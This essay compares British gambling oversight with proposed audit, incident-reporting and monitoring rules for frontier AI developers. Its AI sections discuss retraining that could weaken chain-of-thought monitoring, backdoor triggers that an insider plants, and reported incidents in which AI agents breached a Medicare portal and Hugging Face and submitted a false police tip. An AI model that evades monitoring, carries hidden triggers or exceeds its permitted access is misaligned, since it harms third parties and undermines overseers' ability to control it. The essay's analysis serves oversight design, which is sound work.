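A measured return to player (RTP) of 87% would be unremarkable after 10,000 spins but would almost certainly indicate a fault after a million. Smaller faults take longer to find. If an error lowered the RTP to 94%, a check after a million spins would have only about an even chance of raising an alert. A check after four million would have a 98% chance, but by then players would have lost an extra £40,000.

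The Gambling Commission's *Live return to player performance monitoring of games of chance* has a similar table for a slightly more volatile game, and suggests measuring the last 30 days of play every day, because a much longer period could hide an error that a recent update introduced. With a margin like the one above, a sound game will fail about one check in 20, so a single failure does not prove a fault. A company can widen the margin, but only until a sound game fails one check in 100.

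Averages can also hide faults. Suppose the game above has 100,000 spins on mobile phones, where an error has cut the RTP to 90%, and 900,000 spins elsewhere at the correct 95%. The overall return would be about 94.5%, which is within the margin, but the mobile version would usually fail if measured separately. The Commission has seen errors that affected only a game's mobile version, and it expects companies to check each channel separately where fairness could differ between them.

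Complaints are another source of evidence. The Gambling Commission says that when a player doubts a game, the company can't just reply that the game passed its tests, because "errors can evade testing". Once a company confirms a fault that changed a game's RTP, it must report how the fault got through internal and external testing, however small the effect. The Gambling Commission's *Remote game and/or software payment faults* explains that several small faults may reveal a wider weakness at the company or its test house.

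Return-to-player (RTP) monitoring can't detect faults that leave the return unchanged. British rules require at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one slot game and the next, because research has linked faster play with greater risk to customers. Companies test this themselves. In May 2025, the game supplier Stakelogic discovered that one of its games allowed a new spin after 1.97 seconds. According to the Gambling Commission's *Stakelogic BV Public Statement* (2026), Stakelogic had timed its games with a manual stopwatch. It retested its whole British portfolio only after the regulator made enquiries, and found 15 more games that were too fast, many by 42 milliseconds or less. The breaches occurred at various times over four years.

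### When an insider changes a tested system

Sorting and monitoring work better against honest mistakes than against deliberate tampering. Eddie Tipton was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied several US lotteries with the computers that drew their winning numbers. He installed code that let him predict the numbers on certain dates. *Iowa officials relieved as seven-year saga starting with suspicious Hot Lotto ends* (Boshart, 2017) reported that Tipton pleaded guilty and received a sentence of up to 25 years. Iowa had withheld a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot because the people claiming it behaved oddly, but other states had paid nearly $3 million in rigged prizes.

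The association routinely sent its software for outside verification. But *Criminal Complaint* (Freymiller, 2016), a Wisconsin investigator's sworn account of the allegations, states that a file in that state's machines was not the one the association had submitted. The outside test could therefore have been sound and still not have applied to the machines in use. An accomplice also told investigators that the replacement file would have passed a simple comparison with the original.

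Statistical monitoring of the results would also have had little chance of detecting the code, which, according to the complaint, altered only four of roughly 300 Wisconsin draws in three years. The association's own investigation failed to establish how Tipton had rigged draws, according to CFJC Today's *Report says alleged lottery fixer acted alone* (2016). Investigators found the code only when they located an old machine in Wisconsin that he had not been able to wipe.

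An outside audit after Tipton's arrest found that the association lacked security protocols and oversight. Iowa's lottery security chief recommended suspending four games immediately. Fox Business' *Memo* reports that the lottery's chief executive refused after the audit's author told him there was no evidence that anyone was then exploiting the weaknesses. Tipton had already lost his job, and the machines he built were out of service. The lottery later stopped using the association's random number generators, and lottery operations tightened security and divided duties among more people. The World Lottery Association's *Code of Practice for the WLA-SCS:2024* (2024) now advises that no individual or team should be able to affect a game's integrity without oversight.

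The insider who tampers with a system can also be an inspector. While working for the Nevada Gaming Control Board in the early 1990s, Ronald Harris secretly altered the program its agents used to check slot machines. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine to inspect it, the altered program installed the cheat. Harris was later sentenced in Nevada, where prosecutors had identified at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’* reports that he was one of only five people who reviewed electronic games such as keno for the Board, and that the Board changed its internal controls after the case.

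Several British controls would make such frauds harder. Independent developers must review changes to critical code, and someone must compare the software before and after a change to look for undocumented alterations. Companies should also keep old versions of their code, which would have helped Tipton's investigators. A test house's report includes the software's digital signature, a value that should no longer match if anyone alters the program. The signature protects players only if someone other than the builder checks it against the software actually running.

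### Retraining a player-protection algorithm

In Britain, no outsider has to retest a player-protection algorithm when the operator retrains it or changes a threshold. The rules require retesting after a major change, which they define as one that may affect the fairness of a game, and the standard annual audit covers only games. The operator must still evaluate its own approach to customers at risk.

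In the earlier example of a casino where gambling was harming 2,000 customers, raising the software's threshold cut the number of them it found from 1,600 to 800. Staff could make that change in a minute without telling anyone outside the company, but correcting the winnings in a rarely reached bonus round would require testing by a laboratory.

Even small details of how a threshold works can matter. The Gambling Commission found that one operator, Immense Group, counted deposits by calendar month and left out a player's first deposit (IGA Group, 2025). One customer lost £5,000 in a month despite a nominal £3,000 threshold. The company's chief executive disputed parts of the findings. Under a calendar-month rule, a player could deposit £2,900 on 31 May and another £2,900 the next day without crossing the threshold.

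The Commission can widen an operator's annual games audit if it has specific concerns, including about its codes of practice. It could use this power to have someone examine a player-protection algorithm, but probably only after evidence of a problem emerged.

A routine retest would not be difficult to design. The operator could run the old and new versions on the same account histories and compare whom they flag. Comparing totals isn't enough, because two versions could each flag 1,000 customers and agree on only 700 of them. An assessor should examine why the new version no longer flags 300 of the customers the old one did. The test would also need repeating even if the software had not changed, because a new type of game or payment method could make old warning signs less useful.

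### A definition of major change for frontier AI

Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers. Between audits, a company could release several models, train existing ones further, connect them to new tools and replace their safeguards. An audit of its release procedure might still be valid after these changes, but findings about a particular model might not be.

The British definition doesn't transfer directly to AI models. A game developer can show that a new sound file didn't change the game's maths. But further training adjusts numbers throughout an AI model, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers which behaviours have changed, so the AI developer has to test for changes in behaviour and will find only those it tests for.

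A better starting point is the British report on an RNG, which must list any limits on its use, such as features of the operating system on which it depends. An AI assessor could similarly list the conditions under which the findings hold, including the model version, its tools, how long it can work on a task, its safeguards and monitoring, and who can use it. A change would then be major if it might

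- make the model more capable in an area covered by one of the developer's danger thresholds
- weaken a safeguard or make the model harder to monitor
- give the model, or the people using it, access that the assessor did not consider
- alter the tests or thresholds the developer uses to judge any of this.

The developer would have to show that a change was minor. Two invented but realistic updates show how this could work.

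Suppose a developer lets an existing model work alone on a computer for eight hours instead of 20 minutes, with no further training. A rule that covered only retraining would not apply. But if the model had a 2% chance of breaking into a test system in 20 minutes, eight hours would allow 24 such attempts. Even if it learned nothing from its failures, its chance of at least one success would rise to 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. The update is clearly major, but the retest could still be narrow, like the British test of a new channel, and concentrate on hacking and loss of control.

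A developer briefly retrains a model to give shorter answers because users find it long-winded. This seemingly cosmetic change might also make the model write down less of its reasoning, which monitoring software may rely on to catch misbehaviour. The developer therefore runs 100 staged cases of misbehaviour on each version. The monitor catches 90 with the old version and 84 with the new one.

The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about three percentage points to a loss of about 15, so the monitor may have become much worse. If the rule required only that the developer find no significant decline, a company could pass by running a small test. The rule should instead require the developer to show that any decline is smaller than a set limit, such as five points. If the old monitor caught 900 of 1,000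 cases and the updated one caught 890, the plausible loss would be at most about four points, and the update could count as minor provided its other tests were also satisfactory. The assessor should choose the cases and keep them confidential.

Each new version of the monitor should be compared with the last version an outsider assessed, not with last month's. Otherwise 12 monthly updates could each make the monitor one point worse and still pass, leaving it 12 points worse by the end of the year.

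AI also needs a different rule on when to test. Britain can reasonably require a slot game to be tested just before release, because the game can't take customers' money until then. An AI model can cause harm while the company is still evaluating it, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed. Outsiders should therefore retest a major change before staff use the new version widely, and the most dangerous experiments should have earlier internal checks. Urgent repairs should be an exception. If attackers have found a way around a safeguard, the company should fix it at once and have the fix assessed within a few weeks.

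The main practical objection is that so many changes would overwhelm the few qualified assessors. Narrow retests would reduce the load, as would checking an annual sample of the changes that developers classed as minor. Britain spreads its audit deadlines over four dates a year so that test houses don't face all the work at once. If assessors still couldn't keep up, developers could combine several changes into one release. Developers would dislike the delay, but users can wait a month for a change such as shorter answers.

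After release, developers could keep running staged cases, much as casinos keep measuring their games' return to player (RTP). They should report results separately for each language and each way of reaching the model, because an average could hide a safeguard failure that occurs only in Swahili.

The fraud cases suggest further checks. An auditor should be able to confirm that the model in use has the same digital signature as the one the assessor tested. Someone should also check the assessors' software, since an outsider with deep access to a developer's systems could misuse that access, as Harris did. But a signature can't reveal a fault that someone planted before the test. An employee could train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and random tests might never include it, just as ordinary checks would probably have missed four rigged draws in 300. For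 a better chance of finding such a fault, an auditor would need records of who changed the training data and code, and evidence that someone else had reviewed each change.

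## Acting on failures

Britain's Gambling Commission inspects how operators treat customers at risk, and usually publishes a notice when it penalises an operator. These notices describe in detail how player-protection systems fail, and researchers can compare them with the accreditations that operators held at the time.

### Four British cases

The Gamesys and Unibet penalties in this table also covered failures to prevent money laundering.

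| Operator and year of penalty | A customer the system missed | Period of the breaches | How they came to light | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betfred's online business, 2026 | Lost £17,900 in 24 hours, just after staff had decided to take no further action | October 2023 to June 2024, and to December 2025 for one rule | Commission inspection, May–June 2024 | £900,000 |
| Paddy Power and Betfair, 2025 | Deposited £25,000 in 25 days before anyone intervened | Various periods from August 2023 to May 2024 | Commission inspection, April–May 2024 | £2 million |
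| Unibet, 2025 | Lost £5,000 within a day of registering and over £16,000 in under three months | January 2023 to May 2024 | Licence review | £10 million |
| Gamesys, 2024 | Lost £17,482 within 34 days of opening an account | November 2021 to July 2022 | Commission inspection, May 2022 | £6 million |

Betfred's main problem was delay. After its system flagged an account for review, it would not flag that account again for seven days, according to the Gambling Commission's *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026). If Maria had played there and been flagged after her first bad night, the system would not have flagged her again for a week, whatever she did. Betfred had also failed to define clearly what it counted as a strong indicator of harm, so nothing could trigger the strictest duties in the British code. That breach lasted until December 2025, about 18 months after the inspection,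 although the Commission credited the company with "swiftly" putting an action plan in place.

Paddy Power and Betfair had several systems for spotting harm, but the Gambling Commission's *Paddy Power Betfair Public Statement* (2025) reports that alerts nearly always came the day after a gambling session ended. One customer staked £86,000 in just over two weeks and received four automated messages, but no employee reviewed the account. Unibet's system did not treat it as a warning when a customer passed a £2,500 loss limit within 16 minutes of registering, according to the Gambling Commission's *£10m fine for online operator Platinum Gaming Limited* (2025).

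At Gamesys, the response to signs of harm could be worse than the detection. The Gambling Commission's *£6m fine for online operator Gamesys* (2024) describes a customer who lost almost £10,000 before staff made contact. Staff then used this "responsible gambling interaction" to recommend new games and promotions. A regulator that only counted customer contacts would have given Gamesys credit for this one.

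The Gambling Commission criticised Betfred for having too little automation, but its enforcement director warned of "over-reliance on automation" in *Paddy Power Betfair to pay £2m for regulatory failures* (2025). The two criticisms are compatible because software can block deposits at three in the morning, when few staff are working, but a person has to find out what is wrong and decide what to do next. Purely manual controls can also fail. QuinnBet relied on a manual process that let customers aged 18 to 24 exceed the deposit limits it had set for them, according to the Commission's *QuinnBet (Gibraltar) Limited to pay £609,104 for regulatory failures* (2026).

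Good software is also of little use if nobody has time to act on its output. The Gambling Commission's *Football Pools Limited Public Statement* (2025) describes an operator that had too few staff and created some customers' risk profiles two months after those customers reached a spending trigger. In the same month the Commission penalised AG Communications, whose daily loss limit had stopped working for some older accounts, letting 176 customers deposit a total of £220,334 beyond the limit. AG also calculated its spending triggers only in euros, so it was sometimes late to notice customers who deposited in pounds. An assessor with a new test account could have found the currency fault but not the broken limit, which affected only older accounts.

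An operator may not know whether its messages have any effect. Bet365 had an "Early Risk Detection System", but the Gambling Commission found that the company could not reliably tell whether customers had read and understood its advice, or whether they needed further help.

All these notices rely on individual customers, presumably chosen because their cases were bad. None gives the share of at-risk customers a system missed, so they can't be used to rank operators. Flutter, which owns Paddy Power and Betfair, said in Sky News' *Paddy Power Betfair to pay £2m for failing to protect gamblers* that there was no suggestion any of the customers reviewed had experienced harm, and that most of its checks now happen in real time. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because an operator is unlikely to learn of harm to a customer it doesn't speak to.

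### Small penalties and repeated failures

The £10 million Unibet penalty was large by British standards. Unibet's parent had revenue of £1,210.5 million in 2023, according to Kindred Group's *Year End Report January* (2024), so the penalty was about 0.8% of the group's annual revenue, or three days' worth. It would be a higher share of Unibet's British revenue. Owler, a business directory that reposted Yahoo's *Online casino fined 6m for failings was given highest-possible safety rating*, estimates Gamesys's annual revenue at $500 million to $1 billion, which makes its penalty roughly 0.8% to 1.5% of a year's revenue. Flutter's revenue was about $14 billion in 2024, and at that rate it takes in £2 million in less than two hours. The Betfred notice gives no revenue figure for calculating a share.

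Earlier penalties had not prevented new failures. In March 2023, the Gambling Commission announced a £2.9 million penalty for the company that runs Unibet (Gambling Commission, 2023). The Gambling Commission's *Sanction for Platinum Gaming Limited* (2025) dates the next set of breaches from January 2023 to May 2024, and most of that period came after the penalty. The Commission called the 2025 case the second enforcement action against the company. The company had also reached an earlier £1.6 million settlement, in a case that began with reports that a convicted fraudster had gambled £629,420 of stolen money with it, according to Racing Post's *Gaming firm to pay £1.6m as Gambling Commission warns industry*.

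Betfred, Paddy Power Betfair and AG Communications had also faced action before. Inspectors visited AG in May 2023, returned in December and found some of the same failings. Companies that improved after a first penalty don't appear in the list of repeat offenders, so these cases don't prove that penalties never work.

The Gambling Commission has since changed how it calculates fines. Under its *Improvements to Commission approach to fining gambling operators* (2025), fines start at a percentage of gross gambling yield, roughly what an operator keeps after paying winnings. The percentage depends on which of five levels of seriousness the breach falls into. The Commission's *Consultation response* discusses its proposal to go above 15% for the worst breaches. For an operator with a yield of £200 million, 15% would be £30 million. The Illinois AI act, by contrast, sets its maximum penalties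 as fixed sums.

Another regulator may take a milder view of the same case. Unibet's operator also holds a licence in Gibraltar, and the Gibraltar Gambling Commissioner responded to the £10 million penalty with a formal caution (*Public Statement*, 2025). The Commissioner considered most of the failings specific to British rules.

### Penalised operators that held an accreditation

From 2019 to 2024 the charity GamCare accredited British operators under its Safer Gambling Standard, which had one basic and three advanced levels. At least one penalised operator held the top level while it was breaking the rules, and two others very probably held an advanced level.

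| Operator | GamCare award | Period of the failings | Did they overlap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamesys | Advanced Level 3, for two years to February 2024 | November 2021 to July 2022 | Yes |
| Greentube (Admiral Casino) | Advanced Level 2, reported in March 2022 | September 2022 to June 2023 | Yes, if the award lasted two years |
| Paddy Power and Betfair | Advanced Level 3, reported in October 2022 | August 2023 to May 2024 | Yes, if the award lasted two years |
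| Entain (Ladbrokes, Coral) | Advanced Level 3 for online brands, May 2022 | 2019 and 2020 | No, the failings came first |

The Gamesys case is the clearest. According to Yahoo, to reach the top level a company had to have "no significant weaknesses" relating to customer risk and go beyond its licence duties. GamCare said Gamesys had not disclosed that it was under investigation, although its contract required it to. But a two-year certificate ending in February 2024 would have begun in about February 2022, three months before the inspection that revealed the failings, so there may have been no investigation to disclose when GamCare made its decision. Either way, GamCare was supposed to judge the company's treatment of customers for itself.

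Greentube had already received a £685,000 penalty for failings in 2019 and 2020 and had to undergo independent auditing, according to City AM's *Admiral Casino owner fined £685k for failing to minimise ‘gambling harms’*. SoloAzar's *Greentube Alderney´s Admiral Casino achieves safer gambling accreditation* reported the company's GamCare award in March 2022. By September 2022 Greentube was in breach again, and in January 2025 the Gambling Commission's *Greentube Alderney Limited Public Statement* announced a £1 million settlement. Staff had postponed phone calls to customers who showed signs of harm, in some cases until the customers reached a higher trigger.

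GamCare had reviewed customers' cases in detail and interviewed key staff, as well as considering written policies, according to iGamingCapital.mt's *Greentube Alderney's Admiral Casino achieves safer gambling accreditation*. Greentube may have done well in those cases, or its practice may have worsened in the six months after the accreditation.

SBC News' *GamCare accredits flagship Flutter brands with ‘top level’ standard* (2022) reported that the assessors noted a "positive culture" around safer gambling at Paddy Power and Betfair. A company with such a culture can still run software that raises alerts a day late.

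An accreditor can't treat a lack of recent penalties as a clean record, because the regulator's findings take years to appear. Entain paid a record £17 million, according to The Christian Institute's *Gambling giant fined £17m after ‘serious failures’*, and the announcement came only months after Entain received its top-level award. But GamCare pointed out that the regulator had reviewed customers from 2019 and 2020. Entain could have fixed its problems by 2022, so the case is not evidence that the accreditation was wrong.

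These overlaps can't show how often accredited operators break the rules. GamCare said every gambling business in the Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's main trade body, had committed to achieving the standard, and 56 operators eventually achieved it. Suppose 50 of 60 large operators are accredited and every operator has a 10% chance of a penalty. On average, five accredited operators and one unaccredited operator would be penalised, even though accreditation made no difference. If accreditation halved the risk, accredited operators would still receive about 70% of the penalties.

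A few cases are enough, however, to show that the top award was not a guarantee. It was supposed to mean that an operator had no significant weaknesses in protecting customers, but Gamesys held it despite having such weaknesses. A customer who chose a casino because of its award, or a regulator who inspected it less often for the same reason, would have been relying on an assurance the award could not provide.

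Parts of the scheme's design may have contributed. As with RG Check, an operator that fell short could work with its assessor on improvements before receiving the award, according to GamCare's *Safer Gambling Standard 2018 v1* (2019). The scheme did have an independent review panel with no gambling industry representative. The regulator told Yahoo that it played no part in third parties' assessments, so GamCare depended on operators to tell it about investigations. An AI law could easily fix this by requiring the regulator to notify a developer's accreditor, in confidence, when it opens an inquiry.

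The Christian Institute's *Betting firm fined £6m for gross failings* reported that GamCare was reviewing its certification after the Gamesys case. The national accreditation body, UKAS, had approved the scheme in 2023, after all the awards in the table, but GamCare was already looking for another organisation to run it. GamCare's *For Gambling Businesses* explains that it found none and closed the scheme in December 2024. GamCare no longer publishes the list of certified operators, so it is hard to check whether others, such as Betfred and Unibet, held an award.

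The Gambling Commission and GamCare could still use their files to compare inspection results for similar operators with and without accreditation. The Commission knows the result of every inspection it made between 2019 and 2024, including those that found nothing serious, and GamCare knows which operators were accredited on each date. This comparison would be much better evidence than any list of penalties.

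### Managers inside Crown and Star

Two Australian states have gone further than fines. Each put an outsider with legal powers inside a casino company after a public inquiry found the company unfit to hold its licence.

Crown, which runs Melbourne's only casino, had for years presented its approach to problem gambling as the best in the world. In 2018 the Victorian regulator's periodic review found the company suitable to keep its licence but recommended 20 changes, including wider use of data analytics to identify customers at risk. Three years later a royal commission under Ray Finkelstein, a former judge, found it unsuitable. He wrote of Crown's "world's best" claim that nothing could be further from the truth, and found that the company had allowed people to gamble for long periods without intervening.

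The royal commission could compel witnesses and documents, and it questioned executives in public. The regulator had been less thorough. In 2017, Victoria's Auditor-General had warned that the regulator paid too little attention to responsible gambling and money laundering when supervising the casino.

Finkelstein did not recommend closing the casino immediately, because that would have harmed the state's economy and people who had done nothing wrong. The government instead gave Crown two years to reform under a special manager, Stephen O'Bryan, who had headed the state's anti-corruption commission. He had access to every part of the casino and all its records, and he could direct the board and veto its decisions. After two years, Crown would lose its licence unless the regulator was clearly satisfied that it had become suitable. The regulator also fined Crown A$120 million in November 2022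 for failures in responsible gambling. In March 2024 it decided Crown could keep its licence.

The deadline put the burden of proof on the company, which is unusual. It is hard to say how much the special manager contributed to the improvement, because the investment firm Blackstone also bought Crown in 2022 and brought in new leaders.

In 2016 the Star casino in Sydney also passed a periodic review. Two years later the accounting firm KPMG reported serious weaknesses in the casino's controls against money laundering, and Star's senior managers reacted with hostility. In 2022 an inquiry by the barrister Adam Bell found Star unsuitable to hold the casino licence. The New South Wales regulator then suspended the licence, fined Star A$100 million and appointed Nicholas Weeks as manager so that the casino could stay open.

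This arrangement went badly. In 2024 a second Bell inquiry found Star still unsuitable. Staff had falsified records of welfare checks on people who had been gambling for hours, and the chairman and chief executive had exchanged messages about preparing for "war" with the regulator. The regulator fined Star a further A$15 million and extended Weeks's term.

Star's manager had full access but could not prevent staff from recording welfare checks that never happened. His presence still made it much harder for the company to persuade the regulator that it had reformed, and a yearly audit based on those records might well have passed the company. The case also shows that a manager needs the power to overrule executives who are waiting for the manager to leave.

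### What a regulator needs to find failures

Britain's Gambling Commission is small for the industry it regulates. The National Audit Office reported in *Gambling regulation* (2020) that the Commission's budget was about £19 million, less than 0.2% of the £11.3 billion that gambling companies kept after paying winnings. Operators fund the Commission through licence fees, but ministers set the fees, so it cannot raise its income quickly when the industry changes. The National Audit Office doubted that it could be fully effective under these arrangements. In its November 2025 budget, the government promised another £26 million over three years, but for tackling illegal gambling rather than inspecting licensed operators.

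The Commission also went 20 months without a permanent chair before the government appointed one in September, according to *Ruth Evans Named Gambling Commission Chair, Ending a 20-Month Interim* (Tupikova, 2026).

The Gambling Commission published its penalties about 19 months after inspecting Paddy Power Betfair, 20 months after inspecting Gamesys and two years after inspecting Betfred. Some of that time is needed to let the company answer the allegations. But a frontier AI developer might replace its main models several times in two years, so a regulator working at this pace would be punishing it for systems it no longer used. AI regulators would need a quicker interim power, such as the power to order a developer to restore a safeguard while the case continues.

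The Commission also has limited access to data. Unlike the French regulator, it does not receive a continuous feed of every customer's play, so it is hard for it to check a company's own safety figures. In the third quarter of 2023, during Unibet's breaches, Kindred reported that 3.3% of its revenue came from harmful gambling, against its own target of zero by the end of that year, according to iGamingCapital.mt. A company that misses harmed customers will report a lower figure than one that finds them. The French regulator's estimate for its online market was 60%. The two measures differ in definition and country, but a gap that wide is a good reason for a regulator to do its own calculation.

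Britain also requires people in certain senior positions at larger operators, including those responsible for compliance and marketing, to hold personal management licences, which the Commission can review or revoke. A manager who could lose a career has a stronger reason to object to a weak control than one whose employer might lose three days' revenue. But none of the notices described here names a manager who lost a licence.

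Operators must also tell the Commission about certain "key events" as soon as reasonably practicable, and within five working days of learning of them. AG Communications broke this rule by sending its notices about suspected money laundering in batches covering several months. A separate licence condition requires operators to report suspected offences under the Gambling Act, which can include their own breaches of licence conditions. Breaches of this duty have led to penalties, as in the Gambling Commission's *Settlement for Maxwell Taylor and Pamela Taylor* (2026), which concerned a business with physical premises.

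The duty has not replaced inspections, however. The Commission's own inspectors found at least three of the four cases in the first table, and the notices mention no operator that came forward first. An operator whose software fails to detect customers in trouble may believe it has nothing to report.

Outsiders have exposed other failures, sometimes years after they happened. The Gambling Commission began investigating PT Entertainment Services in March 2019, after hearing from the family of a 25-year-old man who had taken his own life in April 2017 (*Recent action we've taken*). AI regulators will also need a way for users, victims and employees to reach them directly.

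### A duty to report AI incidents

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The company deserves some credit for publishing them, but it chose when to do so and how much detail to give.

Some of the people affected by failures learned of them months later. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according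 to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

California's SB 53 already requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mainly covers injuries, deaths and signs of catastrophic risk. A false tip that the police treated as spam would almost certainly fall outside it, and the Medicare breach might too.

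A broader duty modelled on the British one would list events that developers must report whether or not anyone got hurt, such as an AI agent entering a system without permission, getting around its restrictions or disabling its monitoring. If OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach by 30 June, a limit of five working days would have required a report by 7 July. The developer should have to tell the owner of the affected system as well as the regulator, since the owner may need to change passwords or warn patients.

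A deadline that starts when the company becomes aware would have helped less in the Philadelphia case, where part of the delay came before the company noticed the tip. To address this, the regulator could require each report to include the times when the event happened, when software first flagged it and when a person first read the alert. It could then ask companies with long delays to explain them. Auditors could also compare the reports with a sample of the developer's logs to catch some incidents that the developer noticed but didn't report.

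Reporting every violation individually would give the regulator more reports than it could handle. If a developer's agents carried out ten million tasks a day and one in 100,000 involved a minor violation of a restriction, that developer alone would file 100 reports a day. It could instead send a monthly count of minor violations, with a random sample described in full, and report individually any that reached an outside system or involved deceiving staff.

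The law also has to avoid discouraging developers from reporting failures. If every report leads to a fine, developers will define incidents narrowly and tell their staff to be careful about what they put in writing. The Gambling Commission counts early admission of failings and cooperation in an operator's favour. An AI law could go further and impose its heaviest penalties for concealment and false reports, with little or no penalty for an incident that the company reported promptly and then fixed. This leniency should end if the same failure keeps happening, as it did at AG Communications.

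### Installing a monitor at an AI developer

A monitor would be useful where reports and fines had failed, for example at a developer that had concealed an incident or repeatedly broken its own safety framework. The embedded evaluators in California's ASSURE Act would work inside every large developer from the start, whereas the Australian managers arrived only after an inquiry had found a company unfit. A developer that needed a monitor would no longer deserve the benefit of the doubt, so the monitor's powers could reasonably be much stronger than an evaluator's.

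Like an embedded evaluator, a monitor could see decisions as staff made them. Under a rule like Victoria's, the monitor could also veto particular decisions, such as a decision to release a model before its safety review was complete.

O'Bryan's background was in law and investigation. An AI monitor might need similar experience and a small technical staff to read training logs and rerun evaluations, since few people could do the whole job alone. The developer could pay for the team, as long as the government chose it. The monitor would see trade secrets and perhaps dangerous information, so the law would have to restrict what the team could take away and whom its members could work for afterwards.

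The monitor's term needs to end with a definite test. In Victoria, Crown had to satisfy the regulator or lose its licence. Frontier developers have no equivalent licence, so legislators would have to choose another consequence, such as a ban on releasing more capable models until the regulator was satisfied. Without one, executives could wait out the monitor's term, as Star's leaders seem to have intended.

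## Where licensed gambling and frontier AI development differ

British slot games go through what Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call approval regulation. A company must have its product tested, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the product can go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) workable and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They do not discuss gambling, but their conditions are easy to apply to it.

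| Condition | Slot game | A casino's player protection | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The regulator can identify what it is approving | Yes, one version of a game | Partly, because software and staff practice keep changing | Partly, because other companies and users can modify a model |
| Tests can measure the harm | Yes, by comparing the actual return with the intended one | Partly, through substitutes such as questionnaires | Poorly, for catastrophes |
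| The regulator can see whether the company did the tests | Yes, from the test house's report | Mostly through inspections | Only as far as the law or the company allows |
| Companies cannot easily operate out of sight | Only partly, because unlicensed sites exist | Only partly, for the same reason | Large training runs are hard to hide, but modified copies are not |

Player protection does not fully meet some of the FDA's conditions, but Britain still regulates it, through licence conditions and inspections instead of approval in advance. The gambling precedent could therefore be useful for AI even if AI also falls short of the FDA's conditions. Whether it is depends on how common the harm is, who suffers it, what prevention costs the company, what a regulator can forbid, and how easily people can go elsewhere.

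### Common harms and rare ones

Gambling harm is common enough to measure with a survey. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain (Annual Report 2025)* surveyed 20,775 adults, and 2.4% scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index. Among people who had gambled in the past year, 2.7% reported a severe consequence, most often relationship breakdown.

A casino with 100,000 customers would have 2,400 problem gamblers if its customers matched the national average of 2.4%. It would probably have more, because the survey behind that average includes people who never gamble. A large operator could test a new kind of phone call on about 9,000 customers and compare them with 9,000 others. If the call cut the rate from 2.4% to 1.8%, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

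Suppose an AI model fails dangerously in one task in a million, and a new safeguard also prevents a quarter of those failures. The same kind of trial would need about 220 million tasks in each group.

A test that finds no failures may be weak evidence of safety. If a model fails in 1% of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence level is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure.

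| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in ten million tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

Drug regulators have an easier job than regulators of frontier AI would. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which doctors have studied for decades, can measure, and see often enough to analyze with ordinary statistics. The list of things that could go wrong with a drug is usually manageable, but some of the worst things that could go wrong with frontier AI may not be on anyone's list. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial regulators ran stress tests before 2008 but did not imagine a bad enough fall in house prices.

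When a harm is rare, assessors can measure something more frequent that comes before it. The FDA often approves drugs based on whether a tumour shrinks, for example, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. An AI assessor could similarly measure how often a model gets past each of its safeguards. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each one goes through 300 trials without failing. Each safeguard's failure rate is then at most about 1%, so if they fail independently, the chance of all three failing together is at most about one in a million. Supporting that claim would take the developer 900 trials, instead of the 3 million needed to test for the joint failure directly.

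But if a single trick can defeat all three safeguards, the chance of all three failing could still be as high as 1%. Assessors would have to test the safeguards together and look for shared weaknesses, such as three monitors relying on the same model. Nobody can check a measure of AI safety against a record of catastrophes, the way cancer researchers can eventually check whether shrinking tumours meant longer lives.

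Assessors have more evidence than they did when Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, because they can now study smaller failures such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Even so, an AI accreditor will be able to say much less than a gambling regulator about whether its scheme reduces the harm that matters most, so it should make narrower claims. For example, it could report that it found no way past a company's safeguards in 300 attempts, but it would be guessing if it said the company was safe.

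### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

A casino knows the names of most of the people it might harm. It can phone or survey them, and they can complain or bar themselves from gambling. Their families suffer too, but they often know the cause and can sometimes do something about it. In Germany, a third party can now apply online to put someone on the national register of banned players, according to Forschungsstelle Glücksspiel's *Newsletter April 2026 (02/2026)* (2026).

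People at risk from AI may have no dealings with the developer. The Australians whose data was in the Medicare portal had no say in whether OpenAI ran the agent that broke into it. A hospital can't bar itself from the effects of a model that helps criminals attack hospitals. An assessor could interview all of a developer's customers without meeting anyone likely to be a victim.

Weil thinks this difference undermines a common argument for letting companies pay their own assessors. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical goods, and he thinks the arrangement works because the buyers are usually the people a faulty product would injure. Because buyers want safe products, manufacturers have a reason to want serious tests. AI customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers.

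Customers don't do much to discipline gambling companies either. In a survey of German online gamblers, only 59% said they paid attention to whether a site had a German licence, and among those who used only unlicensed sites, 14% did. A person with a gambling problem may prefer a site that never calls to check on them. Gambling regulators have therefore had to make protection compulsory, and the case for doing so is stronger in AI, where the people at risk are not even customers.

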